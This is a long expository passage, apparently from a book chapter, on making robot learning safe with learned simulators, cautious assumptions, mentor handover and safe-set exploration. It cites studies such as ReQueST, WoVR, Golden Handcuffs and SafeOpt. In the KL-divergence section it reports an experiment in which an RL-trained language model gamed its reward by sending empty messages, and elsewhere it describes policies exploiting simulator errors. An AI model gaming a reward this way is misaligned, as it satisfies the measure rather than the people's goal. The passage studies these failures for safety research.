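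ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", uses a learned simulator to collect human corrections before the machine acts at all. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced the method and tested it on simple two-dimensional tasks, with a program standing in for the human raters. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, then tried it with real people and a 3D game world. The learner, or agent, saw this world through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples from a platform without walls. Falling off the edge counted as an accident. The method had five steps:

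1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the world. They were to explore it thoroughly but safely, and recorded about 15,000 short runs.
2. A neural network learned from these runs to predict future camera images. This was the learned simulator.
3. The simulator generated 500 runs from random actions. For a clip from each, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these ratings from the images.
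4. The researchers searched for imagined runs that the reward model scored especially high or especially low, and a contractor rated 200 of those as well.
5. The agent entered the actual game world. It repeatedly simulated 128 random plans, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first half and planned again.

Step 4 matters because a reward model can be wrong in ways that random runs don't reveal. For example, the kitchen robot's highest-scoring imagined handover might throw the cup into the person's palm, scoring well because the cup arrives quickly and still mostly full. A rater who sees the video can mark it down before the robot tries it with a real cup. The 2019 version also looked for runs on which several reward models disagreed, and for runs unlike any the user had already rated.

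The exploration took 160 person-hours and the ratings took 10. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. However, the finished ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

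Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new simulator and collected new ratings. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original one. So the simulator did not need examples of accidents, at least in this game.

The agent needed detailed ratings. When the contractors could only label moments "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", it barely collected one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random runs showed an apple being eaten. Rare accidents pose the same difficulty, since a rater cannot correct a mistake that the simulator never generates.

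### The cup over the stone floor

In the game, an agent close to the edge sees something different from an agent in the middle of the platform. A rater can therefore mark down moving toward the edge, and the agent learns to turn back before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks give no such warning. Their example is a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is too late to save it. Recordings of careful handling show many held cups and no falling ones, so the simulator has little basis for predicting the fall and the rater has nothing to mark down.

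They suggest recording drops with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalise to porcelain. The robot might also stay safe just by keeping to behaviour that people rated well, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. But this didn't work in another version of the game, where the agent had to avoid touching certain blocks on the way to the apples, so it had to learn specifically about the danger. A handover is like that version, because the robot has to bring the cup to the same hand it must not scald.

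The raters must also be able to recognise the danger, and a video doesn't show them how hot the tea is.

### Successes that exist only in the simulator

Since 2022, learned simulators have become good enough to train policies for real robot arms. These policies are often *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers usually train a policy to imitate demonstrations first, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which needs far more attempts than they want to make on hardware.

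*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when those attempts are imagined. The simulator may show the gripper closing on an object and lifting it when the same movements would miss on the real robot, so training rewards movements that fail. Jiang and colleagues call such mismatches hallucinations and give two causes. The simulator builds each piece of video on the pieces it has already generated, so small errors grow. The policy also changes as it learns, and soon makes movements unlike those in the simulator's training data.

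Suppose the simulator generates half a second at a time, and each segment has a 3% chance of introducing a lasting physical error. A ten-second run then has a 46% chance of containing one. If the run instead starts from a real image taken 2.5 seconds before the end, the chance is 14%.

WoVR applies this second idea by starting some imagined runs from recorded images just before the point where the robot tends to fail. It also keeps the first real image as a fixed reference throughout each run, which stops the scene from drifting. Once the policy improves, the researchers record new runs with it and retrain the simulator on them.

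They tested the system on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. LIBERO is a physics simulator, but in these tests it stood in for the real world. WMPO, the other method in the comparison that uses a learned simulator, lacks these safeguards.

| Training method | Average success after cloning one demonstration | Average success after cloning all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
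| Cloning, then direct online training | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| Cloning, then WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| Cloning, then WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

Every method except cloning alone used 2,500 trajectories from the benchmark for each set of tasks, so WoVR still needed "real" experience but got more out of the same amount. Old recordings were also less useful than new ones. On two of the four sets, replacing 1,000 of the simulator's 2,500 training runs from the original policy with runs from the improved policy raised success from 77.5% to 82.5%.

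Jiang and colleagues raised average success on physical robots from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, with three tasks per arm. They trained the simulators for these six tasks on 930 physical runs by policies at various stages of training, so partly trained robots had to make mistakes in the real world before the simulators could reproduce them.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, show why expert demonstrations alone are not enough to tune a learned simulator. They replayed recorded movements from a real arm inside two versions of the simulator. Of 20 interactions that had failed in reality, the version tuned only on demonstrations showed 11 as successes. After the researchers added the robot's own runs, including its failures, the simulator showed only 1 of the 20 as a success. It also showed 4 of 30 real successes as failures, up from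 2. The samples are small, but the drop in false successes is large. The first version made more of these errors because experts rarely show what happens after a mistake, which is also why the cloned drone flew towards a tree.

VLAW raised the arm's success rate by 39.2 percentage points on tasks such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. Training on imagined runs accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the improvement came from the 500 physical runs.

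#### Checking imagined results

Training software can try to filter out a simulator's false successes. In *WISE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the simulator to predict outcomes only when the robot is interacting with an object, and they keep the runs short. Their software predicts the outcome of each candidate movement twice and discards a group of candidates if the repeats rank them differently or give very different rewards. On five simulated tasks, the method raised one policy's average success from 49.7% to 59.5%. On three of those tasks, it also beat a version that predicted outcomes throughout the task, by 68.3% to 60.4%, while making predictions in about 80% fewer situations.

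Repeating a run can expose random errors, but not consistent ones. A simulator trained only on secure grips may show the same false success both times. Someone has to compare simulated outcomes with real ones to catch this kind of error.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, again with LIBERO standing in for the real world. For each of 384 starting situations, they had an existing training example and four alternative movements, none longer than 0.4 seconds. A reward model scored an imagined video of each. It gave the highest score to one of the alternatives in 310 situations, but the actual outcomes showed that 219 of those alternatives were worse than the example they would have replaced.

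Average quality still rose slightly, because the 91 improvements were larger than the typical loss. That result may be good if the only aim is a higher success rate, but not if some of the 219 worse movements involve hitting a hand.

Kong and colleagues then trained an *auditor*, a second model that estimates when a high score is likely to be wrong. With the auditor and a minimum required advantage, the system made only 111 replacements, and more than half of them (59) were worse. Policies trained on the resulting selection still succeeded 76.25% of the time, compared with 74.23% with the reward model alone and 73.25% with the original examples.

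Another of their tests measured how much the imagined videos contributed. A reward model given only the first image, the instruction and the planned movements picked the best of the five candidates 30% of the time. Adding imagined video raised this to 33%, while adding video of the actual execution instead raised it to 51%. Imagined video therefore gave about 15% of the improvement that real video did.

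The auditor also worked on a physical robot, where it raised the number of selected runs that finished cleanly, for instance without a collision, from 35 to 42 out of 60. But that test used recordings of real runs, so it supports using the auditor to sort past attempts and does not show that the auditor can vet a movement before the robot makes it.

### Predicting what a person will do

In all these experiments, objects move mainly because the robot moves them. A person in the kitchen moves for their own reasons and also changes what they do in response to the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the usual simulated human as a simplified agent with set patterns of motion and basic reactions. They warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave.

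Suppose the simulated person always pulls their hand back when the gripper comes within 20 centimetres. Training may then favour swinging the cup straight across the table at full speed, because this never hits the simulated person. If real people pull back 98% of the time, a robot that passed every test in the simulator will encounter a hand that stays put about four times a day.

Engineers could randomise the simulated person's reach, speed and reaction time, as they do friction. They can measure friction by dragging a cup across a table, but they have no comparable way to list everything a person might do. Someone may lean in to look at the gripper, reach early because the arm has slowed down, or try to catch a falling cup.

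A learned simulator could pick up such habits from recordings, but the recordings show how people behaved around the robot used at the time. If that robot was slow, people may have got used to reaching in early. They might do the same with a faster policy, at least at first, and the recordings contain no example of what happens next. WoVR addresses a similar problem by recording the improved policy and retraining the simulator. Doing the same here would mean running the new policy near people before anyone knows how they will react.

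Researchers measured this problem with fish in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026). They trained policies for a robot in a fish tank, using four different models of guppy behavior. When they ran a policy with a fish model it hadn't trained with, the robot reached substantially different goals. They then put the robot in a tank with a live guppy and measured how much the real interaction differed from each simulation.

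Builders of a kitchen robot could copy the first half of this experiment. If a policy is safe with one simulated person and collides with another, its safety depends on an assumption about people that may be false. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence, because they might all share a mistake, such as assuming that people always notice the arm. The second half, the live test, is harder to copy because it exposes a person to the risk that the simulation was meant to avoid.

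### Whether simulated safety predicts real safety

A simulator may be useful for testing a policy even if it isn't accurate enough to train one. The evidence for this is good for ordinary task success. *H2RBench* (2026) compared policies trained and tested in reconstructed scenes with counterparts trained and tested on a physical robot, and found a strong correlation between their success rates. The simulator also ranked the policies in nearly the right order. When it reversed two, their real success rates differed only slightly, with an average worst case of about six percentage points.

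*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar result with a simulator based on a video generator. The team checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, and it correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance more than an unfamiliar background. It was less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, where all of them did badly.

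A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but a harm budget requires an actual rate. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, even when the simulation ranked the policies correctly. Injuries are also much rarer than failed grasps. Even 1,600 real trials without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate is below about one in 530. At 200 handovers a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean an injury about every three days.

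The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. They edited hazards into pictures of a tabletop and generated videos of what the robot would do. In one, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team set up both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

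These examples don't show how often the simulator missed hazards or invented them. Its clips lasted only eight seconds, and it had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere beside the gripper. Simulation is therefore better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. Engineers can use props to check a predicted collision and then fix its cause, but if a video shows no collision, the simulator may just have got the contact wrong.

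Tests on real hardware also have limits. *HazardArena* (2026) gave a real robot arm both safe and unsafe instructions, using a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette and a power strip disconnected from the mains. A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop in reach. With these precautions, researchers can see whether a real arm starts a dangerous movement. But a mannequin doesn't flinch or reach for a cup, so the test cannot show whether a person's reaction would have prevented the injury or made it worse.

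### Which corrections can happen without a person nearby

For walking and flying, simulation has already replaced much of the trial and error on hardware. ReQueST showed that ratings of imagined runs can also replace some live corrections, if the simulator generates the mistake and a rater can see the danger coming. For example, a person can give a low rating to a run in which a robot arm swings too close to a face, without sitting in front of the arm.

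Simulation has reduced the number of real attempts needed for grasping, scooping and folding, but has not eliminated them. WoVR and VLAW both needed hundreds of physical runs, including failures. These failures can happen away from people. The kitchen robot can drop plastic cups, spill cold water and crush lids in an empty room, and an operator can correct it by remote control or label the recordings afterwards.

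Corrections that depend on a person's response are much harder to replace. They are needed when a hand arrives early, when a grip feels insecure to the person taking the cup, or when a movement makes someone pull away and knock over the teapot. Recordings of people with an earlier robot may help, but only to the extent that people treat the new one the same way. So when the robot first works beside someone, it will meet situations for which it has no reliable data, and its behavior will depend on what its designers had it assume about untried actions.

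## Starting from cautious assumptions

Suppose the kitchen robot has used one grip thousands of times, earning an average of 0.8 points per handover. It could also try a new grip. Given its data, the new grip might earn a full point every time, or it might pop the lid and scald someone, which the designers score as −100.

Many trial-and-error algorithms score each action by the best result the data still allow, an approach called *optimism under uncertainty*. The new grip then scores 1 against the old grip's 0.8, so the robot tries it. With *pessimism under uncertainty*, the robot scores each action by the worst result the data allow. It keeps using the old grip because the new one scores −100.

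An optimistic robot corrects its wrong guesses by trying actions and seeing the results, but a trial may scald someone. Wrong guesses by a pessimistic robot harm nobody, but they can last forever because the robot never collects the data that would correct them. It therefore needs another way to learn, such as a mentor, recordings, or trials in situations where a mistake would do little harm.

### When the robot can decline to act

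In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study a robot that has no mentor but already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each new situation it can *commit* (follow that policy) or *abstain* (do nothing and earn zero). Committing earns at most one point but can lose any amount. The robot sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

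Each situation is a point in space. At the centre is a familiar situation where committing pays off, and distance from the centre measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing can change only gradually with distance, by at most one point per unit in the examples below.

Liaw and Plaut prove that a robot that commits in its first situation, whatever that situation is, can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first situation lies at distance 1 with probability 1/2, distance 2 with probability 1/4, distance 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds half a unit to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls by one point per unit of distance, the average loss is infinite too. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first try doesn't help, because later situations are just as likely to be extreme. Real losses are finite, but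 rare and extreme situations can still dominate the average. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once don't account for this risk.

They also prove that caution can't protect a robot if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps and every situation lies 10,000 units from the centre. In one world, committing always earns one point. In another, it always loses 9,999. The robot can't tell which world it is in until it commits, so it must either risk losing 9,999 points on a single try or give up a possible 10,000 by never trying. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, even though the robot can now choose to do nothing.

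Their algorithm works when at least some situations are reasonably familiar:

1. Draw a *trusted region* around the centre, and abstain everywhere outside it. The radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 14 for a million steps.
2. Divide the region into small cells.
3. Commit in each cell until the results show that committing there does harm, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the cell. From then on, abstain in that cell.

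The robot is pessimistic only outside the region. Inside, it acts optimistically and commits until the evidence goes against it. Liaw and Plaut accept this because a single mistake inside the region loses at most about 14 points, in a run that could earn up to a million.

The cautious algorithm did well in all four simulated settings tested, in runs of up to 500,000 steps. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three but failed badly in the fourth, where very unfamiliar situations were common and committing in them did harm.

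The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. With one measurement per situation, the main term of the bound is T^(2/3) times the square of the logarithm of T. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.9 million for a million steps, which is more than the total reward a perfect robot could get. The bound becomes informative only after tens of millions of steps, and extra measurements make it worse.

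The guarantee also doesn't fit injuries well. The trusted region grows with the length of the run, so a robot on a longer run accepts larger single mistakes. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, no error is irreparable if the run is long enough. That makes sense for broken cups but not for scalds, so near people, builders would have to set the region's size by the worst injury that could happen inside it.

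### When doing nothing is dangerous

Abstaining isn't always safe, and neither is pausing to ask for help. A robot lifting a patient out of bed can hurt them by letting go, and perhaps by holding still. If a self-driving car stops in the fast lane, another car may hit it from behind. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls it restrictive to assume that a machine has an emergency stop that works in any state.

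In such cases the fallback has to be an action, like lowering the patient back onto the bed or steering to the hard shoulder. The machine must also switch to it early enough, because a car that has already drifted between two lorries may have no safe way to reach the hard shoulder.

### Letting a mentor take over

A mentor who is ready to take over can supply the fallback action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the mentor's behaviour as evidence of what is safe. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so any action the mentor might take is safe. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor takes the best action at least some of the time.

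The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. It drops a hypothesis once its probability becomes low enough. The learner acts on its own only if the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the mentor act. For example, a robot won't lift a cup by its lid if one remaining hypothesis implies that a careful person would never do so.

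If the learner plans about H steps ahead, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and it makes about H^(1/4) queries. For a million steps, H^(1/4) is only about 32. But both bounds grow as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a list of 100 hypotheses multiplies them by 1,000. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers an infinite range of models of the world, rather than a finite list, and updates their probabilities as it learns. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

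Suppose the robot gives 90% probability to a model in which the lid is secure, 8% to one in which the lid pops when the cup tilts, and 2% to one in which it pops when the gripper squeezes. At a setting of 95%, the robot plans for the first two models and ignores the danger of squeezing. At 99%, it plans for all three.

The agent asks its mentor when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of a query falls to zero. They give no rate for either, so builders can't tell from the result how many queries to expect.

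The safety result is more unusual, because the designers don't have to define the catastrophe in advance. For any event that hasn't happened yet, such as a lid popping near a face, the agent's range of models includes a doomsday model that matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can contradict it. If the agent is pessimistic enough to take this model into account, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

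The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of probability it covers and w is the starting probability of the doomsday model. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to guarantee a chance of at most 1%. At 95%, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. An agent that covers nearly all of its probability must also plan around a huge number of far-fetched dangers, and Cohen and Hutter don't give a practical way to compute such a plan.

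### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without searching for the worst case. "Golden handcuffs" are rewards that make an employee reluctant to leave a job. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts by assuming that they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose (unrelated to the L of local generalization). Once the agent has been getting good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying something new and a risk of losing a great deal.

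The agent averages over every computable description of the world and gives simpler descriptions more weight. Some descriptions match everything that has happened so far but predict that every reward after some new kind of event will be −L. Such an event lowers the agent's predicted value, even if the event is harmless.

Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns probability p to all its future rewards being −999. Its predicted value, an average of future rewards that gives earlier ones more weight, is then at most 1 − 1,000p. The agent hands control to a mentor when that value is −1 or below, so a one-in-500 chance of disaster is enough to trigger the handover. For instance, a person might take over the arm the first time a child reaches for the cup.

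#### How often the mentor leads

An agent that avoids everything new would never discover that its mentor knows a better grip. So at step t, even if nothing looks dangerous, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3). These periods become rarer over time, but their length grows with the logarithm of t.

If the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, which was the length of one handover in the earlier examples, the formula gives these figures:

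| Step | Chance of starting a mentor-led period | Length of the period | Share of steps the mentor leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | about 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | about 26% |

At ten movements a second, the robot reaches its billionth step after about three years of operation. The mentor's share tends to zero, but a person would be steering for much of the robot's working life.

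The agent also hands over when its predicted value is too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety handovers stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. The limit is the product of L, the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and a factor that grows with the complexity of the world. With L at 999, a horizon of 100 steps and a world that takes only 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps. The actual number may be far lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

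#### What the agent achieves

Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent does almost as well as its best mentor, or better, at nearly every step. More precisely, for any small number ε, the agent falls short of that mentor by ε or more on fewer than about T^(2/3+ε) of the first T steps. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, again leaving out constants.

This result compares the agent's future with what a mentor could achieve from the same position, so it does not measure the loss from irreparable errors the agent has already made. Protection against those errors requires a separate safety result.

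That result depends on how hard an event is to recognise. If the shortest program that recognises it is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some fixed constant C, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has. Each extra bit therefore doubles the L that the designers need. A program that recognises a scald in camera images could easily take more than 1,000 bits, and 2^1,000 has 302 digits. Since the limit on safety handovers rises in proportion to L, the agent could then need a mentor for longer than any robot will run.

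The guarantee also stops applying to an event once the mentors have caused it often enough, so the agent could then cause it too. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never discover a useful technique that is beyond its mentors.

Nobody can run this agent exactly, because no computer can average over every computable world. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they have not tested this. Compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, theirs has a simpler rule for handing over and can learn from several mentors. It also comes with rates, which make it possible to estimate how much of a person's time it would take.

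### Staying close to what people do

Designers can penalise a learner for behaving differently from a person, instead of deciding which actions look dangerous. Developers of language models often do this during reinforcement learning, using the *KL divergence* to measure the difference. If the learner is certain to take an action that the person would take with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), in units called nats. It is about 6.9 nats for an action that a person takes one time in 1,000. For an action that a person would never take, it is infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules that action out.

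But designers usually have only a model that imitates the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator should be unsure what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to tossing the cup across the table, a budget of 10 nats allows the robot to toss it.

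More training data helps surprisingly little. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, an ideal imitator allows a policy that pursues reward almost without restraint. The penalty for switching to that policy doesn't depend on the amount of data. Extra data can only make such events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to get cheerful replies from the student, within a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to make the student reply with nothing too. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none.

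When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the trained teachers with the original, it chose the original 84.7% of the time at a budget of 10 nats and 88.7% at 20. The silent teacher was harmless, but a robot could use its budget in the same way, using some of it to start an odd movement and then little more to continue.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

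| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the cup over slowly | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Put the cup on the table | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Toss the cup | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to only 70%, so the robot asks for help the other 30% of the time. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a robot that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real person. An earlier proof by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda about how quickly the need for help declines implies that the expected number of questions grows no faster than T^(2/3). But nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a simple group of neural networks where catastrophe is possible, because all of them might miss the correct model.

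### Learning from recordings

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting the machine act. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) notes that this avoids the risks of live trials, such as damaged hardware. Unlike behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so the policy can learn to prefer the better of two recorded grips.

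Offline training can go wrong when it estimates the value of a grip that nobody recorded. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and training favours whichever action has the highest estimate. A robot that learns by acting would soon try an overrated grip and find out that it is poor, but an offline learner never finds out because it has only the recorded data.

Pessimism helps here by lowering the estimate for any action with little data behind it. Suppose the recorded grip has an estimated value of 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.05, and the unrecorded grip has an estimated value of 0.95 with a margin of 0.6. After subtracting the margins, the recorded grip scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.35. *Disentangling perception and reasoning for improving data efficiency in learning cloth manipulation* (2026) lists such conservative objectives among the standard remedies.

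#### From a cautious policy to a better one

A pessimistic policy may be safe but slow. Wendl and colleagues' method, called SOOPER, uses such a policy as a fallback while the machine learns something better:

1. Train a conservative policy from recordings or in a physics simulator.
2. Before each new action, add the harm so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the harm from taking the action and then switching to the conservative policy.
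3. If the total is below a set budget, take the action. Otherwise, switch to the conservative policy.
4. Use the new data to improve a learned simulator, and train the next policy there.

With a budget of 10 and a harm so far of 4, the machine can take an action with a forecast harm of 5 but not one with a forecast harm of 7. In the learned simulator, a run ends whenever the machine would have to switch to the fallback, which teaches it to find good behaviour that avoids the switch. The training also rewards actions whose results are uncertain, so the machine favours them as long as the pessimistic forecast stays within the budget.

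Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car, controlled 60 times a second, that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The conservative policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repeats, the car learned to earn on average about twice as much reward as that policy, and it stayed within its safety limit throughout. In a simulated navigation task, they instead trained the conservative policy on 2 million recorded steps, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit. For a kitchen robot making ten decisions a second, 2 million steps would be about 56 hours of recordings.

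These are strong results for a learner that doesn't use live corrections. But the limit applies to the expected total harm in a run, so it may allow an occasional collision, which is acceptable when the car hits tyres but not when it could hit a person. The guarantee also assumes that the conservative policy is safe to begin with, and the car started again from a new position after each run.

Recordings don't speed up every part of later learning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) tested robots with already trained policies on six simulated manipulation tasks. Also training their value estimates on recordings gave no advantage over starting those estimates from scratch.

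### The price of caution

If a pessimistic robot has no mentor and no useful recordings, it may never learn anything new. Even mild pessimism can make a robot useless, for instance if it puts every unfamiliar cup back on the shelf. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Where a person is watching and can step in, some researchers choose optimism instead. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, so that it explores in that direction.

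Caution also depends on how newness is measured. Liaw and Plaut use distance, Ebtekar and Cohen use the length of a program, and SOOPER uses disagreement between neural networks. Each of these measures can overestimate or underestimate how new something is. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels, so a robot that compares images may stop working for no good reason. A thin plastic cup can look almost the same as a sturdy one and then collapse in the gripper. Making the robot more pessimistic about unfamiliar cups won't help if it classes the thin cup as familiar.

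None of these experiments measured how many human corrections a cautious start avoids. SOOPER comes closest because its car improved without any, but the car drove around tyres rather than people and started with a good simulator. For learners with a mentor, the proofs show only that the need for help eventually becomes rare. In the Golden Handcuffs example, the mentor would still be leading about 70% of the time after a million steps.

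## Restricting what the machine may try

A pessimistic robot that has never made a fast handover will never try one. Its builders can solve this with *safe exploration*, letting the robot speed up a little at a time and only as far as its results justify. The robot starts with a *safe set* of settings that are safe to try according to current evidence, and each good result may add a few similar settings. The approach suits machines with only a few settings to tune, such as the speed of an arm or the current in a medical stimulator, where a small change usually has a small effect.

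### Widening the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method called SafeOpt. It relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that uses the trials so far to predict the result of every setting, with a margin of error for each. The margin is narrow near settings the machine has tried and wide elsewhere.

Suppose the builders want to know how fast the kitchen robot can carry a full cup. They practise with cold water and measure the smallest gap between the water and the rim. This gap must be at least 5 millimetres. They know that 20 centimetres per second is safe, and they assume that each extra centimetre per second shrinks the gap by at most half a millimetre.

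1. After a few runs at 20 centimetres per second, the model estimates the gap at 12 millimetres, give or take 2. The lower bound is therefore 10.
2. That leaves 5 millimetres to spare, enough for another 10 centimetres per second. All speeds up to 30 join the safe set.
3. The robot tries 30. The model estimates the gap there at 9 millimetres, give or take 2, so the lower bound is 7 and speeds up to 34 join the set.
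4. More runs at 30 reduce the margin of error to 1 millimetre. The lower bound rises to 8, which admits speeds up to 36.

In symbols, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × (distance between x and x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ is the lower bound, h is the safety threshold and L is the limit on how quickly safety can change, as in local generalization. Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings that might allow neighbouring ones to be added to the set. It tries whichever has the widest margin of error.

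Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every setting the machine tries is safe and the machine eventually finds nearly the best setting it can reach. That may not be the best setting overall. If the water sloshes badly at 40 centimetres per second but settles again at 60, the robot will never get to 60, because it would have to go through the unsafe speeds around 40 first.

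The proof holds only if the starting point is safe and the value of L is correct. It also defines safety by a setting's average result. At a speed where the average gap is exactly 5 millimetres, about half the runs may fall short, so the builders need a threshold somewhat larger than the smallest gap they can accept.

The proof also requires very wide margins of error. For 90% confidence at the tenth trial, its formula gives more than 170 standard deviations on each side, if the measurements are reasonably precise. With margins that wide, the safe set would hardly grow. Engineers typically use about two standard deviations instead, which works better but gives up the strict guarantee. A later formula allows much narrower margins, but the builders must supply a limit on how sharply the true safety score can vary, which they rarely know.

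### Tuning spinal stimulators on patients

Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt partly for people with spinal cord injuries. A surgeon implants a strip of electrodes over the spinal cord. Current through some combinations of electrodes can help a paralysed person stand or grip, but other combinations can be painful. With 16 electrodes, each positive, negative or off, there are about 43 million combinations.

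The 2015 paper tested SafeOpt on artificial problems, film ratings and stimulation data from injured rats, but not on patients. On the rat data, an ordinary optimiser soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the settings it could reach.

Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, worked with two paralysed patients who were practising standing. Their algorithm made 414 comparisons between stimulation patterns and used each result to update its estimates for similar patterns. It found all the patterns that clinicians had picked by hand, plus some good ones they had missed. The algorithm had no safe set, but the clinicians had cut the options to between 1,000 and 10,000 beforehand, and a trainer stood on each side of the patient.

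The next study did use a safe set. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced StageOpt in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. StageOpt first widens the safe set, then looks for the best setting inside it. They used it over 10 weeks and 564 trials to help one patient, who was paralyzed in all four limbs, to grip. StageOpt never tried an unsafe setting, and after about 400 trials its choices were better than the physicians' best.

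These results are encouraging, but they come from one patient. Even if the trials were independent, 564 trials without an unsafe pattern would show, with 95% confidence, only that such patterns occur in fewer than about one in 190 trials. The method also assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. Ten weeks of practice may have strengthened the patient's grip, in which case the algorithm did not cause all of the improvement.

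#### When there are too many settings

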